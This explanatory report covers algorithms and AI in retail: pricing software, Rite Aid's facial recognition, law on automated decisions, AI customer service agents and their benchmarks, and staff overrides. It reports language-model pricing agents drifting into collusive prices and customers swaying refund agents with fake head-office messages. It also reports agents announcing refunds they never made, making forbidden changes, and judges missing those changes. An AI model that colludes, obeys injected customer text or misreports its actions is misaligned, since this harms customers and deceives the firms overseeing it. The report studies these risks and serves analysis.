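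Better demand forecasts should also have helped stations with no competitors, so the pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. But the researchers had to infer who had adopted the software, and they couldn't inspect it to see what it had learned.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had pairs of language-model agents set prices for 300 rounds in a market much like Calvano's. Each agent saw past prices and profits and could leave written plans for itself. The agents soon reached prices above the competitive level, without long training. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes the study as work on collusive outcomes that no human designed, and says the three researchers claim to be the first to study such outcomes experimentally in language-model agents.

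Small differences in the instructions changed the prices. Agents told not to undermine profitability charged more than agents reminded that a lower price usually sells more, although neither instruction mentioned cooperating with the rival. The researchers traced part of the effect to the agents' tendency to avoid price wars. A shop owner who writes "protect our margins" in a prompt could therefore also affect how hard the agent competes.

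Newer work studies other forms of coordination. *Institutional AI* describes a 2024 experiment in which language models with memory, acting as firms, divided up a market by each specialising in some of the products, without messaging each other. It also cites a 2026 study by Affonso in which platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents, leaving customers worse off. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) studies markets in which sellers use different language models, as real competitors often would. The evidence on language models still comes mostly from simulations, which are simpler than real markets, where costs change and new firms enter.

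Competition law mainly prohibits agreements between firms, but two pricing programs may each learn to avoid a price war without any agreement. Reviewing individual prices wouldn't reveal the problem, because each one can look like a sensible response to a competitor's price. Each firm also has little incentive to investigate, since its margins have gone up.

### The threshold for a flag

A system that looks for theft or fraud estimates the probability *p* that a person has done something wrong, and the firm decides how high *p* must be before it acts. Let *H* be the harm of accusing an innocent person and *L* the loss from missing a guilty one. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*H*, and doing nothing has an expected cost of *pL*. The firm should act when the second is larger, which means when

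*p* > *H*/(*H* + *L*).

Suppose a shop would lose $20 from a theft and puts the harm of searching an innocent customer at $480. It should search someone only if it is more than 96% sure that they are stealing. If an employee just asks whether the customer needs help, the harm of being wrong might be $1, so a 5% probability of theft is enough. A bank can reasonably hold a card payment at a probability of fraud far too low to justify calling the police, if the customer can release the payment by text message.

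Most of *H* falls on the customer. If the shop counts only its own costs, say a $5 apology voucher, the threshold for a search drops from 96% to 20%. The shop will then search many more innocent people, even though its software is just as accurate as before.

Thieves are also rare, which makes most flags wrong even when the system sounds accurate. Suppose one visit in 1,000 is by a thief, and the system flags 90% of thieves and 1% of everybody else. In 100,000 visits there are 100 thieves, of whom it flags 90. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest visitors. The chance that a flagged person is a thief is

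90/(90 + 999), or about 8%.

That is enough to justify an offer of help but nowhere near enough for a search. For 96% of flags to be right at the same detection rate, the system could flag only about one honest visitor in 27,000. A manager who takes "90% detection" to mean that nine flags in ten are right has confused the share of dishonest visitors the system catches with the share of its flags that are right.

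### Rite Aid

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of its stores from 2012 to 2020 to look for suspected shoplifters. The FTC (2023) described how the system worked in a complaint to a federal court. Rite Aid disagreed with the allegations (Claims Journal, *Rite Aid Banned from Facial Recognition Tech Use For 5 Years*, 2023) but settled, so they were never tested at trial.

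According to the FTC, Rite Aid's security staff built a watchlist of people they suspected of crimes in its stores, using photos from security cameras, phones and occasionally news reports. Rite Aid told them to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and the list grew to at least tens of thousands of people. Many of the photos were blurry or badly lit. The system compared visitors' faces with the list and sent an alert to employees' phones whenever a similarity score passed a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen with its vendors. Employees had instructions to approach most people on the list, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused.

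A longer watchlist produces more false alarms even if the software stays the same. If the chance of a false match with any one photo were one in a million, a visitor compared with 30,000 photos would have a 3% chance of falsely matching at least one. Over five days, a single photo on Rite Aid's watchlist generated more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores from New York to Seattle. Another photo, which staff in the Bronx added in May 2020, generated more than 1,000 alerts by July, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles.

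Rite Aid told employees to act on an alert only if they believed the match was right, so a person formally made each decision, but employees had little basis for judging a match. The alerts showed them both photos but generally not the similarity score. Nobody had trained them to compare faces, and most entries on the list had no name to check. Employees also sometimes responded more harshly than instructed. When an alert's instructions were only to observe someone or provide customer service, they recorded asking the person to leave more often than observing them.

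Rite Aid employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false facial recognition match. In another store, they called the police on a Black woman after the system matched her with a photo of what staff described as "a white lady with blonde hair". About 80% of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with facial recognition were in areas where they weren't. Alerts with low similarity scores were more likely to be wrong, and they were more common in mainly Black and Asian areas and for people on the list with typically female names.

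An internal Rite Aid presentation in favour of expanding the programme listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance". The company had considered the risk to its reputation but not the harm to the people it accused. It didn't test the system's accuracy before using it, even though its contract with the first vendor expressly gave no guarantee of accuracy. Later software let employees record whether a match was right, but they recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of alerts between December 2019 and July 2020. A customer wrongly told to leave a shop may just go home, leaving the company with no record of the mistake to learn from.

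The settlement bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years. The company must also delete the photos and any algorithms it built from them, the FTC announced. If it uses another biometric security system, it must first have proof that the system is accurate, notify people it adds to a watchlist or acts against, and shut the system down if errors put customers at risk, according to the FTC's guidance to businesses on the case. The Record's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using AI facial recognition following abuses* reported that Rite Aid said it had stopped using the technology before the investigation began.

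### When a score decides how a firm treats someone

The FTC brought the Rite Aid case under a general law against unfair business practices, whereas the European Union has a specific rule on automated decisions. Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. When the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

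Firms seemed able to get around the word "solely" by having an employee sign off on each score. The EU's Court of Justice limited this option in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA to explain her score. It gave her only general information, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that otherwise nobody would owe her an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the lender would not know how the score worked.

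In a second case, decided in February 2025, a mobile-phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a formula alone would not be enough. If the scoring company claims a trade secret, a regulator or court has to weigh that claim against her rights.

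The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to reword Article 22 as a list of conditions under which firms may make automated decisions. The proposal would also clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The EU's separate AI Act classes credit scoring as high-risk. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind until December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

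Britain has already loosened its version. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data-protection provisions took effect in February 2026, firms can make significant automated decisions on a wider range of legal grounds. They must still tell people about the decision, let them challenge it and let them ask for human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The Act counts a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, and a manager who approves 300 proposals in ten minutes may not be meaningfully involved in any of them.

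Rules from California's privacy regulator apply from January 2027 to automated decisions about matters such as loans, housing, jobs and healthcare. They require firms to give notice and, with some exceptions, a chance to opt out. A firm can avoid these requirements by involving a person who knows how to interpret the system's output, reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Rite Aid's employees probably didn't know enough about interpreting their system's output to qualify. But the rules wouldn't have protected the customers those employees stopped, because California's list of significant decisions doesn't include telling someone to leave a shop.

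## Customer service agents that can refund, cancel and promise

Rite Aid's software could only send an alert, which an employee then had to act on. An AI customer service agent talks to the customer directly, works out what the firm owes, and can issue a refund or cancel an order through the firm's systems. It can also make promises, which may cost the firm money even when the agent cannot make payments.

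### One refund request

Suppose a customer tells a shop's AI agent that a $60 kettle arrived cracked and asks for her money back. The agent first has to identify her, typically by matching an email address, or a name and postcode, to an account. Many phone requests go wrong at this step. It was the main bottleneck in the voice tests of *τ³-Bench*, from Sierra, which sells customer service agents, because an agent that mishears one letter of an email address can't complete any of the later steps.

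Next, the agent reads the refund policy. If the policy doesn't cover her case, a language model may make up a plausible rule, such as a 90-day window that other shops offer. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) deleted the policy from the instructions of an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The agent still completed 56.8% of retail tasks, compared with 61.2% when it had the policy. On airline tasks, where the rules about bags and fare classes are harder to guess, success fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. Invented rules are therefore probably a greater risk for a shop with unusual terms.

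The agent then looks up the order through a tool connected to the shop's database. It has to find the right kettle, confirm the delivery date and see whether the shop has already refunded it. If the lookup fails, the agent may carry on as though it had worked. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, a study from Microsoft and several universities, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) attribute about 80% of failed attempts to agents that didn't recover from a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful search.

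When the agent decides whether a customer qualifies for a refund, she can try to persuade it. She might claim that an employee has already promised the refund, or paste in a message that appears to come from head office. A language model processes the firm's instructions and the customer's words as one stretch of text, and may give her words more weight than the firm intended. Anthropic employees talked an AI shopkeeper into giving them discounts. Benchmark scores may not reflect this risk, since the simulated customers in Li and colleagues' tests cooperate with the agent and never change their goal.

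A firm can enforce some rules by building them into the agent's tools. In τ-bench, the software returns an error if the agent enters a payment method that isn't in the customer's account, whatever the customer has told the agent. But the agent fills in how many bags an airline passenger has to pay for, so a persuasive passenger might get one free.

If the agent approves the refund, it calls a tool that moves the money. It then records what it did and tells the customer. The agent can send the wrong amount, refund the wrong item, or pay twice because the first attempt seemed to fail. It can also announce a refund that it never made, and nobody may notice until the customer checks her bank account.

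The agent can escalate a case to an employee at any point. If it escalates too rarely, it pays claims it should have questioned, and if it escalates too often, the staff have as much work as before. Extra checks don't necessarily fix this. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) added checks that verified the evidence before an agent changed a record, sent a rejected change back to the agent for correction, or stopped the agent and handed the case to a person. The checks didn't significantly reduce forbidden changes. In the cases Im traced, the summary given to the checks left out the order's status and the customer's identification, so the checks rejected valid requests.

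### τ-bench and eight successes in a row

Most tests of these agents derive from τ-bench, which Sierra released in June 2024. Its retail part has 115 tasks in a fictional shop with 500 customers and 1,000 orders. A second language model plays the customer from a script that the agent can't see. In one task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she wants whichever saves her more. The agent has to work out that returning the bottle saves $54.04 and the exchanges save $41.64, tell her both figures, and return the bottle.

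A program grades the attempt by comparing the shop's final database with the only correct one, and by checking that the agent gave the customer the information she asked for. This grading is objective but misses some violations. An agent that returned the bottle without asking her to confirm would break the shop's rules and still pass.

A shop that handles thousands of refunds needs an agent that gets the same request right every time. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed. If an agent attempts a task *n* times and succeeds *c* times, the estimate for that task is

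pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. The published figure is the average over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in nine attempts out of ten has a pass^2 of 36/45, or 80%.

If an agent has a 90% chance of success on every attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of completing the same task eight times in a row (its pass^8) is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Another agent could also average 90% by always completing 90% of tasks and always failing the other 10%, and its pass^8 would be 90%. The second agent would be much easier to delegate to, because a firm could learn which requests it gets wrong and send those to staff.

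GPT-4o completed the retail tasks in about 61% of attempts, but its pass^8, the chance of completing the same task in all eight attempts, was just under 25%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been 2%, so the agent could do some tasks reliably. Yao and colleagues examined 36 of its failures. In 55% of them the agent entered a wrong detail or gave the customer wrong information, in 25% it misunderstood the shop's rules, and in 19% it completed only part of the customer's request.

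### Scores in late 2026

Newer models have nearly solved the original retail tasks, according to the published scores collected in AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail* (2026), so researchers have built harder ones. Li and colleagues' retail tasks involve 11 separate systems, and their benchmark also covers hotel bookings, car insurance and two kinds of internal support desk. Salesforce's benchmark, described in Cao's *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), has 555 tasks in nine areas of business. In March 2026 Sierra added a fictional bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents, and Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking* ranks models on it. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), by the simulation company Veris AI, tests voice agents on phone calls to an energy supplier, some with a television on in the background.

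| Test | Best score per attempt | Source |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench retail | 91.9% (Claude Opus 4.6) | AnotherWrapper |
| CRM-Agent-Bench | 83.6% (best of 16 systems) | Cao |
| ThinkingBox retail | 82.2% (Kimi-K3) | Li and colleagues |
| τ³-Banking | 51.3% (Qwen3.8 Max) | Artificial Analysis |
| VAmoS phone calls | 44.7% (best of 14 set-ups) | *VAmoS Part Deux* |

A high score on one set of customer service tasks is a poor predictor of the score on another. Claude Opus 4.6 leads on the original retail tasks, but it completed 68.6% of Li and colleagues' retail tasks and only 8.3% of their car insurance tasks. The later Claude Opus 5 scored 80.7% on Li and colleagues' retail tasks and 65.8% on car insurance, while GPT-6 Astra scored 71.7% and 46.6%.

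Models with similar average success rates can also differ in reliability. Across all five of Li and colleagues' business areas, Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of attempts and completed 47.5% of the tasks on all 20 attempts. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model that anyone can download, succeeded on 51.7% of attempts. It completed 89% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts but only 11% every time. A firm could delegate nearly half of these tasks to Claude Opus 5 with some confidence, but it would first need to identify which tasks the model completes consistently.

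The bank tasks are hard even for a model that doesn't have to search for the rules. When Sierra launched the test, the best model completed about 25% of the tasks, and about 40% when it was given exactly the documents it needed. Scores have risen quickly, though. The best reached 37.4% by May, according to Victor Barres, one of the benchmark's developers, and has since passed 50%.

Agents still perform worst on phone calls. In Sierra's tests, text agents that reasoned before replying completed about 85% of tasks, while voice agents completed 26% to 38% when the calls included noise, accents and interruptions. Rules and limits that work well for a shop's written chat may not be enough for its phone line.

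### Checking a live agent

A real shop has no answer key like a benchmark's, so many firms use a second language model as a judge to pass or fail each conversation. Im compared such a judge with the benchmark's own scoring in 2,160 simulated conversations. The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it read a conversation twice, but its verdict matched the benchmark's only 56.2% of the time.

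The judge was worst at catching agents that did something forbidden. In one conversation, an airline agent cancelled a booking against policy, but the conversation ended politely and the judge passed it. Two people independently labelled 120 of the conversations and found 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change. The judge passed at least ten of these, even when it had the policy. A stronger judge passed six without the policy. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the conversations that the agent had handled correctly.

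A simple rule caught all 11 by comparing whether the database had changed with whether it should have. The rule needed the answer key, so a shop can't use it directly. The nearest equivalent would be for employees to decide a random sample of claims from the order records before looking at what the agent did.

Customers are not much better judges. Callers in the energy tests often accepted incorrect outcomes, and a customer who gets a refund she wasn't entitled to is unlikely to complain.

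### Assisting staff and replacing them

In the best-known field study of AI in customer service, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,000 support workers at a software company as it introduced a tool that suggested replies. Workers with the tool resolved about 15% more issues an hour, and less experienced workers gained the most. Workers still chose what to send, so the study can't show what would happen if the software replied by itself.

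Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, studied seven randomised experiments on a large cross-border shopping platform between September 2023 and June 2024. Three experiments involved customer service or disputes, and each compared AI with a different alternative.

The largest gain came where there had been no service. Shoppers who asked a question before buying normally got an automatic message that nobody was available. In a trial with 44,614 shoppers, two-thirds got a chatbot instead, and sales to them were 16.3% higher than sales to the rest. The chatbot didn't replace human agents, so the increase measures the value of getting an answer compared with getting none.

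The closest test of replacing workers with AI involved chargebacks, in which a customer asks the bank to reverse a card payment. A few outsourced workers had been contesting these for sellers who didn't respond, mostly with standard templates. An AI agent that took over this work raised the success rate by 15%. Some of the customers who lost may have had a fair complaint, so the higher success rate doesn't show that more disputes were decided correctly.

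In the third experiment, AI assisted English-speaking staff in the Philippines by translating their chats with customers in real time. Customers' reported satisfaction rose by 5.2%. The platform's analysts produced this figure and the one for chargebacks, and Fang and colleagues couldn't check either against detailed data.

AI also rewrote search queries and product descriptions, which typically raised sales by 2% to 3%, but two advertising experiments found no detectable effect. Returns and customer ratings didn't get worse in the experiments that measured them. One of the five researchers worked for the platform and two were its consultants. The main gap for delegation is that the researchers had no access to the chatbot's conversations, so nobody outside the company can tell how often it gave shoppers wrong information or whether it promised them anything.

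### Klarna since 2024

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, went further than most in replacing customer service staff. In February 2024 it announced the first month's results of an assistant built on OpenAI's technology (FF News, *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*). The assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and by the company's estimate did the work of 700 full-time employees. Klarna also reported that customers were as satisfied as they were with staff, that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%, and that customers resolved their problems in under two minutes, down from 11. It expected a $40 million benefit (Fortune, 2024).

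These comparisons make the assistant look better than it is if it took the easier questions, and judging by Klarna's own figures, it may have. If 700 people each worked 160 hours a month, they would have about three minutes for each of 2.3 million conversations. Either Klarna assumed that employees handle several chats at once, or many of these conversations were much simpler than the ones that used to take 11 minutes.

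By mid-2024 Klarna's total workforce had fallen from about 5,000 to 3,500, largely because it didn't replace people who left, according to Perspective AI's *Klarna AI Customer Service* (2026), a software vendor's case study. In May 2025 the chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had cut too deep and was hiring again for premium support. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* describes AI answering the easy questions while people serve VIP customers. Klarna also tested on-demand staffing with workers recruited from its own customers.

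Klarna kept using the assistant after this and gave it more work, although many people concluded that it had failed. On an earnings call for the third quarter of 2025, Siemiatkowski said it was doing the work of 853 full-time employees and had saved $60 million, Customer Experience Dive reported. In February 2026, he said he expected Klarna to shrink from 3,000 people to fewer than 2,000 by 2030 without layoffs, since about 20% leave each year, according to Fortune (2026). At that rate, Klarna would fall below 2,000 in two years if it hired nobody, so the plan leaves room for a fair amount of hiring.

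Klarna's record is good evidence that a firm can use AI to handle most of its customer service chats for two years, but much weaker evidence about the quality of that service. Almost all the figures come from Klarna itself, which was preparing to sell shares for part of this time, and none comes from a comparison of customers randomly assigned to AI or a person.

### Setting a refund limit

A firm that lets an agent pay refunds needs to decide which claims a person should check first. Suppose a review costs $4.00 and catches every error, and the agent wrongly pays 3% of claims. Reviewing a claim for an amount *x* then saves 0.03*x* on average, which is more than the cost of the review when

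*x* > 4.00/0.03, or about $133.

The agent can pay smaller claims by itself, including the $60 claim for the kettle. If it wrongly pays 10% of claims, the limit falls to $4.00/0.10, or $40, and an employee handles the kettle claim.

The result depends heavily on the error rate, which the firm has to measure on its own claims. In Im's tests, agents without extra checks made forbidden changes in 0.8% of retail conversations and 19.3% of airline ones. If every such change had cost the full value of a claim, the limits would be $500 for the shop and about $21 for the airline. If reviewers catch only half of the errors, each review saves half as much and the first limit doubles to about $267. The higher limit wouldn't make the agent any safer, and the firm might do better to improve its reviews.

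Customers can raise the agent's error rate once they learn how to exploit it. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 claims a month below the limit and wrongly pays 30. Someone then discovers that it always accepts a certain story about a lost parcel, and posts the story online. The next month, customers file 80 extra false claims, and the agent pays them all. It has now wrongly paid 110 of 1,080 claims, or about 10%, so the limit should drop to about $39. Honest customers with a $60 claim then have to wait for an employee.

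A customer who fools one employee can't count on reaching the same employee again, but an AI agent runs on the same model in every conversation, so a story that works once will probably work for thousands of people. They will also tend to ask for amounts just under the agent's limit, where the error rate is higher than the average for all claims. Someone can also get around a limit on each claim by making five of them. A firm can add a cap for each customer and another on the total the agent pays out in a day, which would stop a trick from spreading even before anyone understood it.

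These calculations leave out wrongful refusals. When the agent turns down a valid claim, the firm saves money and the customer bears the loss, so a firm that counts only its own payments has little reason to review refusals.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

A refund limit also doesn't protect against a false promise. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

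Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the rule that Air Canada wouldn't consider requests after travel. Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied within a week. Air Canada refused to pay, although an employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

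The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada had a duty to its customer to take reasonable care to be accurate and hadn't done so, and Moffatt had lost money by reasonably relying on the answer. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The link to the correct page didn't help Air Canada's case, because customers had no reason to think that one part of the site was more reliable than another.

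Moffatt received C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 for the difference between the fares paid and the bereavement fares, plus interest and fees. The ruling doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but the same reasoning could apply to a language model that invents a policy, because the tribunal didn't need to know how the chatbot worked, which Air Canada never explained.

The sum is tiny for an airline, but a chatbot can repeat a mistake to everyone who asks. If 5,000 passengers relied on the same answer and each lost as much as Moffatt did, the airline could owe more than C$3 million. A firm could reduce the risk by having the agent copy its terms from an approved text and refer customers to an employee when the text doesn't cover their question.

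### The right to reach a person

Moffatt reached Air Canada's employees but still had to go to a tribunal. Other customers may struggle to get past the AI agent to a person. A refused refund on a kettle may well be too minor to trigger the GDPR's right to human intervention.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and other intermediaries to give users a way to contact them that doesn't rely solely on automated tools. From June 2026, EU rules on financial services sold at a distance let customers dealing with a chatbot or similar tool ask for a person before signing a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. In December 2025, Spain passed a broader customer service law that lets customers of large companies ask for a person. The companies have a year to adapt.

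In 2025, US Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act, which would require firms to tell callers when they are talking to AI and to transfer them to a person in the United States on request. That employee may still have no authority to change what the AI agent decided.

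## When staff should be able to overrule the system

An employee who overrides a system's decision may correct a mistake or introduce one. A few retailers have measured which happens more often, in some cases by secretly ignoring some of the overrides. Staff often intervened far too much, but some of their overrides were worth a lot of money, mostly when the person knew something that wasn't in the data.

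### Knowledge the software lacks

Supermarket managers may override ordering software because it leaves out part of their job. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (van Donselaar et al., 2010) examined orders for 19,417 product-shop combinations across five branches of one chain. Managers regularly moved orders from busy days to earlier, quieter ones. The software did not account for the time staff spend unpacking deliveries, or for the extra sales from better-stocked shelves. If 40 cases of tinned tomatoes are due on a Saturday, a manager may sensibly want them on Thursday, when somebody is free to unpack them.

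The researchers then built a method that learned from the managers' changes and adjusted the software's orders in the same way. It spread the unpacking more evenly than the managers had, while holding stock for about as long. The managers had been right to override the software, but they had much less reason to do so once it allowed for unpacking.

Other knowledge is harder to build into the system. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha worked with an American car-parts retailer whose software recommended slow-selling parts for its shops to drop. Buyers at head office rejected more than half of these recommendations. For 12 months the company followed the buyers' overrides in some shops and ignored them in a random selection of others. The trial covered more than 30,000 products, according to George Mason University's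 *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021).

Staff overrides of the software reduced profit by 5.77% overall, because most parts were in the mature or declining stages of their life cycle, where the software did better. For parts that were new to the market, overrides raised profit by more than 23%.

New parts are hard for the software because the retailer has almost no sales history for them. While a car is under warranty, dealers handle its repairs and get parts straight from the manufacturers, so a part that is new to the retailer may already be selling well elsewhere. The retailer's suppliers know about those sales, and a buyer can ask them. This explanation comes from interviews with people in the business, so the experiment is better evidence that new parts are hard for the software than it is of the reason.

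### When an adjustment improves a forecast

In a later experiment at a car-parts chain, buyers could change the demand forecast, and the software then calculated how much to stock. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) found that this raised profit by 4.92% compared with full automation. The result may differ from that of the earlier experiment because buyers corrected an input instead of the final decision, but the two experiments also involved different tasks, so we can't be sure.

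The gain, measured across 24 buyers and 17,476 products, was very uneven. Kesavan and colleagues show in their appendix that the fifth of products that had earned the most the year before accounted for about 97% of the net benefit. Some groups of lower-earning products did worse with the buyers' changes than without them. The buyers still changed about 80% of forecasts for established products, whether those products earned much or little. They could probably have skipped most of that work without losing money.

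A change in the right direction can still do harm if it is too large. Suppose the software forecasts demand for 100 sandwiches and customers want 110. A manager who raises the forecast to 115 halves the error, but one who raises it to 125 makes it worse. Over many forecasts, let *ε* be the software's error (its forecast minus true demand) and *η* the person's adjustment. The variance of the error after the adjustment is

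var(*ε*) + var(*η*) + 2 cov(*ε*, *η*).

Adjustments therefore make forecasts less noisy only if cov(*ε*, *η*) is below −var(*η*)/2. If someone has no extra information, the covariance is about zero and their adjustments only add noise. In the car-parts experiment, the adjustments added 2,361 to the variance and their negative covariance removed 4,130, so the buyers knew something useful.

*Judgmental Adjustments in Demand Planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2023) checked forecasters' adjustments in six sets of company data from a range of industries and found that they made the forecast more accurate only about half the time. Giving forecasters more information may not help. In two experiments described in *Information use in supply chain forecasting*, forecasters had the average sales increase from promotions, along with details about the coming one. They misread the details, which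 also distracted them from the average.

### Pressure and old habits

Managers may also override a recommendation because somebody wants them to. In FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, Choi, Forker, Grabner and Sedatole describe their study of a car-parts retailer with nearly half a million parts. An average shop can hold about 25,000 of them. A model recommends what each shop should stock, and a handful of managers can change its choices. In the product category studied, managers overrode the model 48% of the time. About four in five of those overrides, or 38% of all decisions, were probably mistakes. In another 10% of decisions, managers kept the model's choice when they could probably have improved it.

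Managers added more value with new parts and parts with volatile demand. They did worse with independent shop owners, who watched their cash closely and saw the model as a ploy to sell them stock. Managers overrode the model about equally often for independent and company-owned shops. But 37% of their overrides for independent shops cut stock, compared with 7% for company-owned shops, and they often left out parts that would probably have sold. Choi and colleagues suggest changing the owners' incentives, for example by supplying parts on consignment, so that owners pay only for parts that sell.

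*Predictive Analytics* (AICPA & CIMA, 2023), a report by the same team, adds that analysts who specialised in choosing stock made worse decisions than generalists. It says the value of an override depends greatly on whether the analyst can gather varied information that the model can't capture, which may be easier in a job with wider contacts.

Volatile demand isn't always a good reason to involve a person. *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and colleagues, 2023) reports a field experiment on demand forecasts for about 1,888 retail products. People helped most with long-range forecasts under low uncertainty, and least with short-range forecasts under high uncertainty. This seems to conflict with the car-parts study, but that study measured the quality of stocking decisions rather than the accuracy of forecasts. Managers can help when they know why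 demand is about to change, but have little to add if they know only that it is unpredictable.

At the fashion chain Zara, managers seem to have overridden good advice out of habit. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) examines software that recommends clearance prices each week to maximise revenue. In a 2008 pilot, the software raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Managers earned more if their revenue rose, so Zara expected them to follow the software willingly. In the winter 2010 sale, they accepted 61.0% of its prices in countries where Zara owned the shops and only 46.4% in franchise countries. Managers often cut prices that the software recommended leaving unchanged.

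Before the software arrived, Zara's managers had cut prices whenever stock looked likely to outlast the sale. This can reduce revenue. A shop that sells 100 shirts at €10 takes €1,000, while one that sells 80 at €14 takes €1,120 and has 20 left over. Managers were more likely to override the software, and by larger amounts, when a product was further from selling out. The software's display encouraged this by prominently showing stock and speed of sales.

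Zara first added a measure of revenue to the display, which had no detectable effect on franchise managers. A year later, the display also began showing each manager the figure for the same week of the previous year's sale. Franchise managers then accepted about 9.5 percentage points more of the recommendations, relative to managers in the other countries. The increase was about 15 points among those who had accepted the fewest. Changing the display cost little, but Zara made each change everywhere at once, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

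### Blocking the worst overrides

The online fashion retailer Zalando has tested whether a firm can tell good overrides from bad ones in advance. Its software sets a separate discount for each product in each country. Category managers, who follow fashion trends closely, can override it with a deeper discount, but theirs applies in every country. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, ranked these overrides by comparing the profit margins that the company's model predicted at the manager's price and at the software's.

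They first took the worst-ranked half, covering about 33,000 products in 12 countries, and blocked a random selection for 15 days without telling the managers. Prices rose by 30% and revenue fell by 60%, but profit rose by 237%. The profit increase is so large partly because one group of these products would otherwise have made a loss.

In a second experiment, the researchers blocked all overrides, whatever their quality, for a random selection of products from a much larger range of about 650,000 in eight countries. Among products with an override, revenue fell by 38% and profit did not change significantly. The effect on profit differed between the two halves of the ranking, and blocking the better-ranked overrides reduced it. A firm in this position does better by filtering overrides than by accepting or banning them all.

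Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando, and two weeks may be too short to measure the cost of clothes left unsold at the end of the season. Using the software's own forecasts to judge the people correcting it is also somewhat circular. Such a filter would be riskiest for new products, where those forecasts are based on the least evidence.

### Accepting wrong advice

Psychologists call people's reluctance to rely on software *algorithm aversion*. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite research showing that it weakens when people can make small changes to the software's output. They also cite studies in which people preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's, even when the algorithm was wrong. Neither tendency would matter much if people overrode bad recommendations and accepted good ones.

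*The Value of Auto-Replenishment* reports a field experiment in which shop managers departed from an ordering system's advice most when it was most precise, and complied more when it was least precise. They probably trusted themselves with products whose demand was easy to predict and left the difficult ones to the software. But the software's advice was also less precise for the difficult products, so the managers deferred to it where their own judgment was most valuable.

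People accept wrong advice even on questions they could have worked out. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 participants at the Wharton School and online. Each participant answered seven questions with a tempting wrong answer. In a famous question of this type, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

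In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong one to others. Participants consulted it on just over half of the questions and followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time.

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
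| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

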